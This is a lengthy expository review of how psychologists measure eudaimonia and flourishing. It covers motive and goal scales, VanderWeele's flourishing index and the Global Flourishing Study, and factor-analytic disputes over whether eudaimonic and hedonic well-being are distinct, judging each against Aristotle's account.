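If eudaimonia is a way of living, its measures should cover what people pursue and why they pursue it. Veronika Huta and Ryan designed the Hedonic and Eudaimonic Motives for Activities scale (HEMA) to measure why. Respondents rate from 1 to 7 how much they approach their activities with each of nine intentions. Five are hedonic, such as "seeking pleasure" and "seeking to take it easy". The four eudaimonic intentions, such as "seeking to develop the best in oneself", cover authenticity, excellence and growth.

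Bujacz, Vittersø and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring hedonia and eudaimonia as motives for activities*, gave the scale to Polish and North American adults and found that the hedonic items split into pleasure and comfort. Asano, Igarashi and Tsukamoto (2020), in *The Hedonic and Eudaimonic Motives for Activities*, found the same split among 1,892 Japanese adults. People in this sample who sought growth and excellence also tended to seek pleasure (the two factors correlated at .72), so hedonic and eudaimonic people are not two separate types. Eudaimonic motives correlated more strongly than pleasure motives with scores on a short version of Ryff's scales (.50 against .36), but the two kinds of motive were about equally related to life satisfaction (.27 and .26).

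HEMA comes closest so far to measuring motive, which Aristotle's account requires. Its weakness is that respondents rate their intentions "whether or not you actually achieve your aim", so someone who has sought for twenty years to develop the best in himself, but has never done so, can still score the maximum of 7. Respondents also rate how they typically approach things, so their scores don't show why they did any particular act.

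There is some evidence that the motives make a difference. Lin and Chan (2020), in *The Associations Between Happiness Motives and Well-Being in China*, describe an experiment in which Huta and Ryan asked students to do more activities with either hedonic or eudaimonic motives. The hedonic group improved on more measures straight away, including life satisfaction and positive feeling, but three months later the eudaimonic group had improved on more of them. In other studies that Lin and Chan summarise, students with stronger eudaimonic motives had better grades, and the people close to them were better off on five of eight measures of well-being, compared with one of eight for hedonic motives. Both findings are only correlations, but they are more interesting than most because they cover more than how respondents feel about themselves. In Lin and Chan's own study of 526 Chinese students,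 eudaimonic motives went with more need satisfaction and less need frustration, and through these with greater life satisfaction and meaning, which supports the route the theory proposes.

Researchers measure goals with the Aspiration Index, which has 35 items, five for each of seven goals. The intrinsic goals are relationships, community, growth and health, and the extrinsic ones are wealth, fame and image. According to *Meaning Matters*, a study of meaning in life during the COVID-19 pandemic, people can rate each goal on its importance to them, how likely they are to attain it and how far they have already attained it. Researchers average the items for each goal. In *Expanding the Map of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Aspirations*, Martela, Bradshaw and Ryan (2019) tested mastery and self-expression as further intrinsic goals and power and social adherence as further extrinsic ones.

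The importance ratings have an obvious problem, since few people will say they would rather be famous than have friends. In *Meaning Matters*, the average importance was 5.05 out of 6 for intrinsic goals and 2.35 for extrinsic ones. Ratings of attainment are more useful because people can admit that they do not yet have what they value.

### The graduates who got what they wanted

Niemiec, Ryan and Deci (2009), in *The path taken*, used the index to study whether attaining a goal benefits people regardless of what the goal is. They recruited 246 students about to graduate from two American colleges. A year after graduation, 164 returned the questionnaires, and 147 of these did so again a year later. The graduates rated the importance and attainment of their goals, the satisfaction of their needs, and several aspects of well-being (life satisfaction, self-esteem and positive feeling) and ill-being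 (anxiety, physical symptoms and negative feeling).

Graduates who placed more importance on intrinsic goals in the first survey tended to have attained more of them by the second (.51), and the same was true of extrinsic goals (.67). Those who had attained more of their intrinsic goals had much higher well-being (.77) and lower ill-being (−.66). Attaining extrinsic goals, however, was unrelated to well-being (.00) and was associated with more ill-being (.38).

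Niemiec and colleagues also looked at change between the two surveys. Graduates who made progress on intrinsic goals gained in well-being (.63), while progress on extrinsic goals made no difference (−.02). When the model included change in need satisfaction, the .63 fell to .16 and was no longer statistically significant. The theory predicts this result if intrinsic goals help people by satisfying their needs.

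The study compared young graduates who had made slightly more or less progress toward wealth, so it cannot show how becoming rich affects people. Hardly any of them were rich, and their average ratings for having attained wealth and fame were 2.30 and 2.19 out of 7. A University of Rochester press release (2009) nevertheless told readers who think "loads of money" will improve their lives to think again.

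The finding that extrinsic success does harm is also fragile. On their own, ratings of attained wealth, fame and image had almost no correlation with anxiety, symptoms or negative feeling (between −.12 and .13). The figure of .38 appears only in a comparison of people with equal intrinsic attainment. Before that adjustment, graduates who had attained more fame and a better image reported somewhat higher well-being. *Wanting* fame or a good image was more consistently linked to ill-being, with correlations of about .2 for most measures a year later.

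Need satisfaction in the first survey was unrelated to need satisfaction a year later (−.09), although most measures were fairly stable over that time. It was also almost unrelated to well-being in the first survey, yet the two were closely linked in the second. Either the theory cannot explain this pattern, or something went wrong with the first year's scores. In both cases, "change" in need satisfaction is little more than its level in the second survey, so the test of the causal chain is weaker than it seems. Hope, Holding and colleagues (2019) later found better support for the chain in a larger longitudinal study, *The path from intrinsic aspirations to subjective well-being*. Intrinsic goals led to well-being partly through need satisfaction and partly through more autonomous motives.

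### Sorting 63 constructs into three categories

By 2019 this line of research was one of many. Martela and Sheldon counted at least 45 ways of measuring eudaimonic well-being, which together used 63 different constructs. These include familiar ones, such as purpose and autonomy, but also clear thinking, material satisfaction, volunteering, being respected and emotional stability. Martela and Sheldon remark that almost anything seems to qualify if it sounds healthy or appealing. They cite a review of five popular instruments that found no element common to all five. Two research teams can therefore both report on "eudaimonic well-being" without measuring any of the same things.

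They propose to sort the constructs into three categories, following a scheme that Sheldon calls the Eudaimonic Activity Model.

| Category | What belongs in it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Eudaimonic motives and activities | What people aim at and do | Helping strangers; intrinsic goals |
| Psychological need satisfaction | How people experience their dealings with the world | Feeling capable; feeling close to others |
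| Subjective well-being | Whether life feels good, whatever the cause | Life satisfaction; pleasant mood |

The first category, activities, is "doing well", and the other two, need satisfaction and subjective well-being, are forms of "feeling well". Activities lead to need satisfaction, which leads to subjective well-being. Martela and Sheldon want questions in the third category to be as free of content as possible, so that they can be a neutral test of different ways of life. Asking people how satisfied they are does not presuppose that friendship or freedom is good for them, whereas asking whether they feel close to others does. They recommend that national surveys measure the three needs alongside subjective well-being, so that governments can learn something about why people are satisfied or dissatisfied.

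The scheme works well for classifying measures. It places HEMA and the Aspiration Index in the first category and Chen and colleagues' scale in the second. It also makes it clear that the older questionnaires mix the two categories. Waterman's total score, for example, adds effort to feelings of personal expressiveness.

### How close this comes to Aristotle

The order of the three categories is Aristotelian, since activity comes first and good feelings follow from it. But Martela and Sheldon count an activity as eudaimonic, and so place it in the first category, if studies show that it consistently raises subjective well-being, preferably over time. For Aristotle, by contrast, paying a debt is good because it is just. If careful studies found that salespeople who mislead their customers feel freer, more capable and closer to their team, Martela and Sheldon would have to call misleading customers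 eudaimonic or appeal to another standard.

The criterion could also make the theory's main prediction true by definition. Ryan and Martela regard it as an open question whether living eudaimonically makes people happier than chasing money does, but it can't be open if only activities that raise happiness count as eudaimonic. Niemiec and colleagues avoid this problem because they sorted the goals into intrinsic and extrinsic before they looked at the graduates' well-being, as any study must for its result to be informative.

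A second difficulty is that people could score high on need satisfaction without being competent, having close relationships or living well. A surgeon whose technique is twenty years out of date may feel entirely capable. A husband may feel close to a wife who is planning to leave him, and a user may feel close to an AI companion. A member of a criminal gang may have chosen the life freely, be good at it and love the other members, who love him back. Martela and Sheldon themselves cite evidence that loneliness and actual social isolation are sometimes only weakly correlated, yet each raises the risk of death by about the same amount. A questionnaire that covers only felt relatedness will therefore miss some of the people at risk.

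The theorists have answers to much of this. Ryan and Martela say that happiness is not the only criterion for a eudaimonic life. They give the example of someone who fights an oppressive government and, as a result, has fewer pleasant days and perhaps dies early. That life may still be morally good, and the person may still feel autonomy and integrity. Martela and Sheldon accept health, work performance and creativity as further tests of an activity. They also place Aristotle in a separate, "objectivist" tradition and say that each tradition serves different research goals. This distinction is fair, but by making it they give up the claim to be measuring what Aristotle meant.

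Another answer is based on human nature, as Aristotle's function argument was. Ryan and Martela see the three needs as a modern, testable version of the same idea. They argue that people raised in nurturing conditions tend to care about others, and they cite research in which people with strong extrinsic goals were more prejudiced and more interested in dominating others. *Living well* also reports that people who live eudaimonically tend to behave more prosocially. If so, need satisfaction and decent conduct usually go together, and the contented gang member is an exception. A need score would then be useful evidence about a population but of little help in judging one person, who may be an exception too.

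Philosophers sympathetic to the theory have tried to add the ethics it lacks. Arvanitis and Stichter (2022) observe that the theory describes the sources of flourishing in general but not a specific process that links morally virtuous activity to well-being, and they try to provide one. Curren and Ryan (2020), in *Moral self-determination*, define moral motivation as responding to moral reasons and to the value of persons, and argue that an education that supports the three needs is likely to produce it. Such motivation is much closer to Aristotle's demand that people choose just acts for their own sake, but none of the scale's 24 items measures it.

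Curren (2023) asks whether experience contains "natural signs of flourishing" that could count as evidence about what is good for people, even if they never settle the matter alone. Snow (2023), a philosopher who works on virtue, treats autonomy, competence and relatedness as intermediate-level personal goods within a broader Aristotelian account that also includes the virtues and external goods such as clean water and health care. In both proposals, need scores are relevant to flourishing but do not define it. For example, a hospital that finds low autonomy among its nurses has found a problem worth fixing, but it would still have to observe their work to learn how well they nurse.

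## Flourishing indices and the Global Flourishing Study

Flourishing indices combine activities, need satisfaction and subjective well-being, which Martela and Sheldon want researchers to keep apart. A flourishing index is a short questionnaire that summarizes answers about several areas of life in one score or category. A government can use it to estimate how many of its citizens are flourishing, or a school can use it to see whether its pupils are doing better than last year.

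The designer of an index makes ethical judgments in deciding which areas belong on the list, how much each one counts, and whether plenty of one good makes up for a lack of another. Novak and Kiknadze (2024), in *Does the good life feel good?*, compare such lists to a bucket: the more goods a life has in it, the better the life, with little thought for how the goods affect one another. They complain that these lists are "difficult to refute but easy to replace", since anyone who prefers other goods can propose another list.

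### Four ways to define flourishing

In 2002, the sociologist Corey Keyes published one of the earliest definitions of flourishing, describing it as complete mental health, which is more than the absence of mental illness. The short form of his Mental Health Continuum has 14 items, and respondents say how often they felt each way in the past month, from never to every day. Three items cover emotional well-being: feeling happy, satisfied and interested in life. Six cover psychological well-being, one for each of Ryff's dimensions. The other five cover social well-being, such as feeling that one belongs to a community or that society is becoming a better place.

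Keyes classifies people as flourishing if they report at least one of the three emotional items, and at least six of the other eleven, "every day" or "almost every day". People who report a similar number "never" or "once or twice" are languishing, and everyone else has moderate mental health. In 2002 Keyes had used a relative standard for feelings. As Novak and Kiknadze explain, a flourishing person had to be in the top third of respondents on positive feeling or on life satisfaction. If researchers recalculated the top third for each new survey, a country could become much happier without any more of its people meeting that standard.

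Felicia Huppert and Timothy So also see flourishing as the positive end of mental health. They identified ten features of flourishing by looking for the opposites of the symptoms of depression and anxiety, and they measure each with one item from the European Social Survey. To count as flourishing, a person must report more positive emotion than the median respondent. The person must also reach the required level on at least four of the five "positive characteristics" (emotional stability, vitality, optimism, resilience and self-esteem) and at least three of the four features of "positive functioning" (engagement, competence, meaning and relationships).

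Both rules require good feelings. Suppose Ruth's husband died recently. She still teaches well, looks after her grandchildren and sees her friends, but on most days she doesn't feel happy, satisfied or much interested in life. Neither Keyes nor Huppert and So would class her as flourishing, however well she does everything else. Novak and Kiknadze use a similar case to argue that the researchers who designed these measures assumed the value of positive emotion without defending it. Aristotle might also hesitate to call Ruth happy, because he thought that great misfortunes damage a life, but he would give her more credit than either rule does for how she bears her loss.

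Ed Diener and colleagues left pleasant feelings out of their Flourishing Scale (2010) because they meant it to complement existing measures of subjective well-being. Respondents rate eight statements from 1 to 7, for a total of 8 to 56. The statements cover purpose, supportive relationships, engagement, contributing to others' happiness, competence, being a good person, optimism and being respected. Ruth could score close to the maximum. Two of the statements are closer to Aristotle's idea of flourishing than anything in Keyes's or Huppert and So's lists: "I actively contribute to the happiness and well-being of others" and "I am a good person and live a good life". But only the respondents judge whether these are true, and the two statements make up only a quarter of the total score.

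In his book *Flourish* (2011), the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed five elements of well-being: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment (PERMA). Julie Butler and Margaret Kern turned them into a questionnaire, the PERMA-Profiler, in 2016. It has three questions for each element and eight more on health, negative feelings, loneliness and overall happiness, all answered on a scale from 0 to 10. Each element's score is the average of its three answers. None of the five elements is a moral one, so a person can truthfully report high accomplishment for progress toward an immoral goal, such as defrauding pensioners.

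In 2014 Lucy Hone and colleagues applied all four definitions to the same sample of about 10,000 adults in New Zealand. Huppert and So's definition classed 24% of them as flourishing, Keyes's 39%, Diener's 41% and Seligman's 47%. Switching from the strictest definition to the most generous would therefore nearly double the reported rate without any change in people's lives. Some of this spread arose because Hone's team had to approximate the definitions with the questions in their survey and choose cut-offs where Diener and Seligman had offered none. Even so, the percentage of a population said to be flourishing means very little unless the definition is given with it.

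### VanderWeele's twelve questions

In *On the promotion of human flourishing*, VanderWeele (2017) objected that most composite measures omit physical health, and also virtue, which Aristotle considered central. He defines flourishing as "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good". Since nobody can list every aspect, he chose five that nearly everyone wants and that people generally value as ends in themselves: happiness, health, meaning, character and close relationships. People want money for what it brings rather than as an end in itself, but he added financial stability to a longer version of the measure because it helps the other goods last. He left out communion with God, which many religious people would include, to keep the measure to widely shared goods.

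| Area | What respondents rate from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Happiness and life satisfaction | Satisfaction with life as a whole; how happy they usually feel |
| Mental and physical health | Their physical health; their mental health |
| Meaning and purpose | How worthwhile the things they do feel; whether they understand their purpose |
| Character and virtue | Whether they always act to promote good; whether they can always give up some happiness now for more later |
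| Close social relationships | Contentment with their relationships; whether these are as satisfying as they would want |
| Financial and material stability | How often they worry about monthly expenses; how often about safety, food or housing (10 means never) |

Researchers call the ten-item version the Flourishing Index and the twelve-item version the Secure Flourishing Index. VanderWeele saw "no clear way of weighting across domains" and proposed simply adding up the answers. He admitted that this is inadequate because money probably matters more to someone below the poverty line than to someone well above it. A single question about life satisfaction avoids the problem because respondents do the weighting themselves. VanderWeele considered this a reason to prefer such a question to longer psychological measures, but he did not think it sufficient, because a person can be satisfied with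 life and still be depraved or dependent on narcotics.

Ten of the twelve questions came mainly from established surveys. VanderWeele wrote the two on character himself. Longer questionnaires existed for particular virtues, but he found essentially no research on covering virtue as a whole with single questions, and he expected any attempt to do so to be only partly adequate. The first statement is "I always act to promote good in all circumstances", including difficult ones, and he meant it to cover prudence (practical wisdom) and justice. He meant the second, "I am always able to give up some happiness now for greater happiness later", to cover courage and moderation.

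To truthfully answer 10 for always promoting good, a respondent must have acted well on every occasion, even when frightened or exhausted, and must know it. Knowing it requires an honest memory of one's failures and the practical wisdom to judge correctly what was good in each case. A manager who hides a surgeon's drinking out of loyalty may sincerely believe that she was promoting good. People with poor judgment are less likely to notice their mistakes, while a conscientious person remembers lapses that others forget and gives a lower answer, so a lower score could reflect a better character. The word "always" also makes intermediate answers hard to interpret. Someone who fails once a year could answer 0 because the statement is false or 9 because it is nearly true.

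The statement about giving up happiness is easier to answer truthfully, but it describes an ability that bad people can also have, such as a burglar who patiently plans a robbery for a year. This ability also has little to do with courage as Aristotle describes it. His main example is the soldier who stands firm in battle, and a soldier who dies there gets no greater happiness later.

The two relationship questions cover only how content respondents are with their relationships, so a father who terrifies his family into obedience and is satisfied with that can rate himself highly on both.

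### When good scores make up for bad character

Suppose Conrad owns a chain of care homes and saves money by neglecting the residents. He is rich, healthy, cheerful and popular, and he thinks his business gives his life a purpose. He answers frankly, giving 9 on ten of the items and 1 on both character items. His average is (10 × 9 + 2 × 1) ÷ 12, or about 7.7 out of 10. VanderWeele reports in *Human Flourishing* that Americans average about 7 in each area except finances, where they score somewhat lower, so Conrad appears to be flourishing more than most other Americans.

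Two of the twelve items are about character, so they make up one sixth of the score. Someone who answered 0 on both and 10 on everything else would still average 8.3. If Conrad had lied about his character and answered 9, his average would have been 9.0.

Suppose Ruth, the widow, fills in the same questionnaire and answers 1 on happiness and on life satisfaction and 9 on the other ten items. Her average is also 7.7. It seems reasonable for her other goods to make up for some of her grief, and many people will prefer this result to Keyes's rule, under which she fails to qualify. But in the average, cruelty is a shortfall of the same kind and size as grief. Aristotle considers them entirely different, because he identifies the human good with activity in accordance with virtue, which health or wealth cannot replace.

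VanderWeele agrees with much of this. He argues that good character "makes the other domains genuinely good", and that a self-contented mafia boss is not truly flourishing. He also holds that someone who has done evil and is happy is in a worse state than someone who has done evil and regrets it. The index would rank them the other way. If Conrad came to regret what he had done, and his answers on happiness and satisfaction fell from 9 to 4, his average would drop from 7.7 to 6.8. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Measuring a life well lived*, VanderWeele's approach covers the different areas "without necessarily prioritizing any aspect over another", but his own account gives priority to character.

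He answers that the overall score is only an average of six "more meaningful domain-specific scores", and that researchers should often report those six separately. Reporting them separately helps, because anyone who sees Conrad's scores as 9, 9, 9, 1, 9 and 9 will notice the 1.

A designer who wanted a single number could also change the formula. One option is the geometric mean, which multiplies the six area scores and takes the sixth root, so a very low score lowers the result more than it would in a simple average. The United Nations adopted it for its Human Development Index in 2010, partly to limit how far one area can compensate for another. Conrad and Ruth would both get about 6.2. To separate them, the designer would have to give character a special role, for example by not counting anyone who scores below 5 on it as flourishing. That would be closer to Aristotle. But the index would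 then depend most heavily on the two questions that people are least able to answer accurately, and Conrad could pass by lying, so a better formula would do little good without better evidence about character.

### The Global Flourishing Study

VanderWeele's questions are central to the Global Flourishing Study, which researchers at Harvard and Baylor universities run with the polling company Gallup. They survey the same people every year and plan to do so for five years, whereas large international surveys such as the Gallup World Poll use different people each time. This brings the study closer than a single survey to Aristotle's demand that we judge a life over time.

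*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first wave, in which 202,898 people took part, mostly in 2023. The researchers chose countries to cover as much of the world's population as possible and to include different religions and cultures, but also for practical reasons. None of the countries is low-income. Mainland China joined with the second data release, and the study now covers 22 countries and the territory of Hong Kong, which together have about 64% of the world's population. Each national sample is meant to represent the country's adults. Besides the twelve questions, participants answer many others, usually one per subject, on subjects such as gratitude, loneliness, trust, pain and religion.

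*Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62.0% of the 207,919 people in the first wave, including those in China, answered the second, and 53.6% answered the third. Some people skipped only the second, so 96,684, or about 46.5%, have answered all three. Gallup was collecting the fourth wave in 2026. Retention varied widely by place. The third wave included 85.3% of the original participants in China but 12.9% of those in Hong Kong, where only 390 people remained. People who stayed until the second wave were older and better educated than those who left, but their initial flourishing scores were only 0.10 higher. Weighting corrects for some of these differences, but even the weighted second wave overrepresents people with many years of education.

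Survey timing also varies between countries. The first two waves were about 418 days apart on average. In mainland China both waves took place within one calendar year, and elsewhere the average gap ranged from 302 days in Hong Kong to 566 in Australia. In Israel, some people completed the first wave before the attack of October 7, 2023 and others after it, so the national average combines responses given in very different situations.

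### What the study has found

The table gives first-wave averages for eight of the 22 places that VanderWeele and colleagues compared, with each one's position in brackets.

| Country | Ten items, without finances | Twelve items, with finances |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 8.47 (1) | 8.10 (1) |
| Mexico | 8.19 (2) | 7.64 (4) |
| Poland | 7.63 (8) | 7.55 (5) |
| India | 7.43 (12) | 6.87 (19) |
| United States | 7.18 (15) | 7.11 (12) |
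| Sweden | 7.04 (18) | 7.10 (13) |
| United Kingdom | 6.88 (20) | 6.79 (20) |
| Japan | 5.93 (22) | 5.89 (22) |

Including two questions about money in the index moves India down seven places in the country ranking and Sweden up five. VanderWeele offers reasons for both versions, so neither is wrong, but anyone who compares countries on "flourishing" has to choose between them.

On average across the countries, scores were flat at a little over 7.0 from age 18 to 49, then rose to 7.36 among people over 80. Earlier research on life satisfaction had usually found a U-shape, with young people doing well and middle-aged people doing worst. VanderWeele and colleagues believe young people really are doing less well than they used to. They will need later waves of the study to learn whether today's young adults will improve as they get older or keep their lower scores.

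In *The things that money can't buy*, Laine Perfas (2026) interviewed VanderWeele for the *Harvard Gazette* about the newest results, which came out in December 2026. Across all the waves so far, richer countries tend to score higher on financial security and on how people evaluate their lives overall, while middle-income countries tend to do better on relationships, meaning and concern for others. Indonesia, the Philippines, Israel, Mexico and Poland have the highest overall scores, as they did on the twelve-item list in the first wave, and Japan and Turkey have the lowest. VanderWeele suggests that close communities and religious practice help the leading countries, and that Japan and Turkey may have lost older traditions when they industrialised quickly, but he describes these explanations as speculation.

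The researchers have also begun to use the repeated answers to look for causes. *Longitudinal Analyses in the Global Flourishing Study* relates people's answers in the first wave to their flourishing in the second, adjusting for many other differences between people. Freedom to pursue what matters most, hope, showing love and care, social support and attending religious services were among the strongest positive predictors, although the effects differed considerably between countries. In the December results, hope, gratitude, good relationships and freedom had positive effects around the world, and these effects were largest in more developed countries.

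Evidence of this kind is better than a single survey, in which researchers cannot tell whether hopeful people come to flourish or flourishing people become hopeful. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2026) explain in *The design and analysis architecture of the Global Flourishing Study* that with three waves of data, researchers can also test whether a change in hope between the first two predicts flourishing in the third. Something they did not measure could still cause both the change in hope and the later flourishing. Also, when the same people rate both their hope and their flourishing, a habit of giving cheerful answers will raise both ratings.

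### Comparing countries and languages

VanderWeele and colleagues warn in their 2025 report against treating the national averages as rankings. Translations may not have an exact equivalent for a word such as "purpose", people in different cultures use a 0 to 10 scale differently, some participants answered online and others by telephone, and the surveys took place in different seasons. Answers to the character questions may be especially hard to compare, because claiming always to promote good may sound admirable in some places and conceited in others.

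It is hard to tell whether Japan's low scores reflect a real difference in flourishing or the way people there answer surveys. Japanese respondents tend to choose the middle of a scale, which would lower their average in a study where most people answer 7 or more. The researchers therefore looked at questions with only two possible answers and found the same low results. This makes it unlikely that the preference for middle answers explains the whole difference, but it does not rule out modesty, which can also affect yes-or-no answers.

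Comparisons within a country are safer, because its people answer in the same language and share more habits. Married people reported more flourishing than single people in most countries, but less in India (by 0.39) and Tanzania (by 0.35). Scores rose with education in most places but fell in Australia and Hong Kong. People who attended religious services more than once a week scored 2.33 points higher than those who never went in Hong Kong, but only 0.15 higher in India. VanderWeele and colleagues rely on such contrasts in their 2026 reply to the economist David Blanchflower, who had argued that researchers learn little from the study that they did not already know and that many of its questions measure basically the same thing. The exceptions show that findings from one country may not hold in another. They are weaker evidence against Blanchflower's suggestion that a single variable underlies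 the answers, because one variable could also relate to marriage differently in India and Mexico.

The results on character are the most useful for judging the index against Aristotle. On average across countries, older people were more likely than younger people to say that they promote good, but less likely to say that they can put off happiness. The index averages these two answers into one character score, so the opposite trends partly cancel out. The study also records whether people say they volunteered, gave to charity or helped a stranger in the past month. These are also self-reports, but they require less self-knowledge because they concern particular acts. Helping strangers became less common with age, even though older people rated themselves higher on promoting good. Frailty could explain this, since a person of 85 may have less strength and fewer chances to help. Older people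 may also have come to think better of themselves. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know what opportunities people had to help and what they did with them.

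## Testing whether eudaimonic scores differ from happiness scores

Even before the Global Flourishing Study, some researchers suspected that many well-being questions measure basically the same thing. In 2008 the psychologists Todd Kashdan, Robert Biswas-Diener and Laura King argued that the philosophers' distinction between hedonic and eudaimonic well-being does not carry over into research. In Heintzelman's summary, they complained that psychologists define eudaimonia too loosely, treat it as morally superior to happiness, and ask why people are happy instead of whether they are. Kashdan and colleagues recommended studying purpose, autonomy and other aspects of well-being separately, without labelling them hedonic or eudaimonic.

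Researchers on both sides have since estimated how closely eudaimonic and happiness scores correlate. Their estimates range from about .45 to .98, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, and two very different estimates come from the same survey. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers adjust correlations before reporting them.

### Removing measurement error

Every questionnaire score contains some noise, because people misread items, tick the wrong box or answer differently after a bad night's sleep. A scale's reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that is not noise. Researchers usually estimate it from how consistently people answer the scale's items, and sometimes by retesting the same people a few weeks later. A reliability of .80 means that about 80% of the variation reflects something steady in the respondents. It does not show what that something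 is, so a highly reliable scale can still measure cheerfulness when its designers meant to measure purpose.

Noise makes two scores look less alike than the traits behind them. Suppose a eudaimonic scale and a happiness scale each have a reliability of .80, and the scores correlate at .70. The standard correction has three steps:

1. Multiply the two reliabilities: .80 × .80 = .64.
2. Take the square root, which is .80. This is the correlation one would expect from two scores this noisy if they measured exactly the same trait.
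3. Divide the observed correlation by that ceiling: .70 ÷ .80 = .875.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two scores have in common, so in this example the correction raises the overlap from 49% to about 77%. The correction assumes that the noise in the two scores is unrelated, so if a sunny morning raises both, the corrected figure will be too high.

Keyes, Shmotkin and Ryff (2002), in *Optimizing Well-Being*, compared the two kinds of score among 3,032 American adults in the first round of MIDUS. They measured subjective well-being by combining a rating of life overall with reports of pleasant and unpleasant feelings over the past 30 days, and eudaimonic well-being with the 18-item version of Ryff's scales. The two totals correlated at .59. Correcting for measurement error, using reliabilities of .91 and .81, raises the correlation to about .69, so the traits share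 a little under half of their variation.

A single figure for all of Ryff's scales hides large differences between them. *A two-dimensional conceptual framework for understanding mental well-being* (Joshanloo and Weijers, 2019) reports a separate correlation for each scale, based on 3,988 Americans in the second round of MIDUS who answered seven items per scale. The table shows how each scale correlates with pleasant feelings, before and after the correction.

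| Ryff's dimension | Observed correlation with pleasant feelings | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Self-acceptance | .60 | .69 |
| Environmental mastery | .58 | .69 |
| Positive relations | .46 | .55 |
| Purpose in life | .44 | .55 |
| Personal growth | .41 | .50 |
| Autonomy | .30 | .38 |

Of Ryff's scales, self-acceptance and mastery come closest to happiness. In *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being*, Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2021) point out that one item, about being pleased with how one's life has turned out, is close to life satisfaction, and another, about feeling worn down by daily demands, is close to negative emotion. Ryff's scales and happiness scores therefore overlap partly because both questionnaires ask about happiness.

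### How one survey produced both .45 and .84

Most research on this question uses factor analysis, which looks for a few unseen traits, called factors, that would explain why some scores are correlated. A score's loading on a factor measures how strongly the two are linked. In exploratory factor analysis, every score may load on every factor. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides in advance which score belongs to which factor, usually sets all the other loadings to zero, and checks how well this model fits the data. Both methods can estimate the correlation between factors with most of the noise in the individual scores removed.

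Keyes and colleagues split their sample at random and ran an exploratory factor analysis on one half and a confirmatory factor analysis on the other. The correlation between a happiness factor and a eudaimonic factor was .45 in the exploratory analysis and .84 in the confirmatory analysis.

A rough calculation shows how the zeros raise the second figure. Self-acceptance and pleasant feelings correlated at .50 in this survey. In the confirmatory model, self-acceptance could load only on the eudaimonic factor, and its loading was .80. If pleasant feelings load at .80 on the happiness factor, the model can account for the .50 only through the correlation between the two factors. That correlation must then be about .78, because .80 × .78 × .80 ≈ .50.

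Keyes and colleagues also tried a version in which self-acceptance could load on both factors, and it loaded .35 on happiness and .49 on eudaimonic well-being. Setting .80 × (.35 + .49 × link) equal to .50 now gives a link of only .56. The software fits all 36 correlations among the nine scores at once, so its estimates differ from these, but fixing loadings at zero still raises the estimated link.

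The psychologist Mohsen Joshanloo has made this the main argument for treating the two kinds of well-being as distinct. Joshanloo (2015), in *Revisiting the Empirical Distinction Between Hedonic and Eudaimonic Aspects of Well-Being*, argues that confirmatory analysis probably overestimates the overlap because it does not allow such cross-loadings. He used exploratory structural equation modelling, a newer technique that allows them, and found correlations of .36 to .60 among subjective, psychological and social well-being in an American sample, and none above .71 in Dutch, New Zealand and Iranian samples.

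The lower figures apply to a narrower form of eudaimonic well-being. Disabato, Goodman and Kashdan (2025), in *The hierarchical framework of wellbeing (HiFWB)*, note that in Joshanloo's results self-acceptance and environmental mastery belong more to the happiness factor than to the eudaimonic one. In the exploratory half of the 2002 study, self-acceptance also loads more on happiness (.74) than on the other factor (.61), while purpose loads at .24 and .79. The .84 from that survey describes how closely Ryff's six dimensions, combined as they are in her total score, go with happiness. The .45 describes a trait made up mostly of purpose, growth and good relationships.

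Joshanloo and Weijers also plotted the scores on a map, placing more strongly correlated scores closer together. In samples from the United States, Japan and Iran, life satisfaction and the two scores for feelings fell on one side and Ryff's six dimensions on the other. This supports the usual grouping into happiness and eudaimonic scores. But the map shows only relative distances, so the two groups could look far apart even if all the scores were strongly correlated.

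### The case for a single trait

The highest correlations come mostly from confirmatory factor analyses. In 2016 David Disabato, Kashdan and others compared hedonic and eudaimonic measures among 7,617 people from more than 100 countries. The hedonic and eudaimonic factors correlated at .96 overall and above .90 in each of seven world regions. Their correlations with other measures differed by only .07 on average.

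Goodman, Disabato and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring well-being*, ran the same test on the PERMA-Profiler with 517 American adults recruited online. PERMA and subjective well-being correlated at .98. That could be because PERMA includes positive emotion, so the researchers removed positive emotion and happiness from the model, but the correlation was still .95. When they allowed cross-loadings, it fell to .85, but the two factors no longer matched the two theories. Relationships grouped with life satisfaction and mood, while engagement, meaning and accomplishment formed a separate group.

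Goodman and colleagues then looked for other differences between the two factors. They correlated both factors with 24 self-rated character strengths, such as kindness and bravery. The largest difference between the two factors' correlations was .07, for self-regulation. They also looked for distinct groups of people, such as those with plenty of meaning and little pleasure, but found only groups that scored low, medium or high on everything.

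The table lists the main estimates. It includes a 2009 study by Gallagher, Lopez and Preacher, which Heintzelman reports, and the corrected correlation that Margolis and colleagues found between Ryff's scales and a measure of pleasant and unpleasant feelings.

| Study | Respondents | Method | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyes and colleagues | 3,032 American adults, split in half | Exploratory; confirmatory | .45; .84 |
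| Gallagher and colleagues | About 4,000 American adults; 591 students | Confirmatory | .78; .92 |
| Disabato and colleagues, 2016 | 7,617 people in over 100 countries | Confirmatory | .96 |
| Goodman and colleagues | 517 American adults | Confirmatory; cross-loadings allowed | .98; .85 |
| Margolis and colleagues | 807 adults, mostly British and American | Correction for reliability | .76 |

Kashdan co-wrote two of these studies and Ryff another, and each found support for the view they already held. Researchers have not agreed on how high a correlation must be before two measures count as redundant. Keyes and colleagues concluded from a correlation of .84 that the two kinds of well-being are "related but distinct", but Kashdan's group would probably have taken the same number as a sign that the measures are redundant.

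The answer format can also change the result. Longo, Coyne and colleagues (2016), in *Support for a general factor of well-being*, reanalysed Huppert and So's data on ten features of flourishing in 41,461 Europeans. Huppert and So had found two factors, one for feeling and one for functioning. Longo and colleagues suspected that the items had separated because they used different rating scales. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, only a general factor was reliable. When they gave 507 new people the same items with a single rating scale, one factor fitted well.

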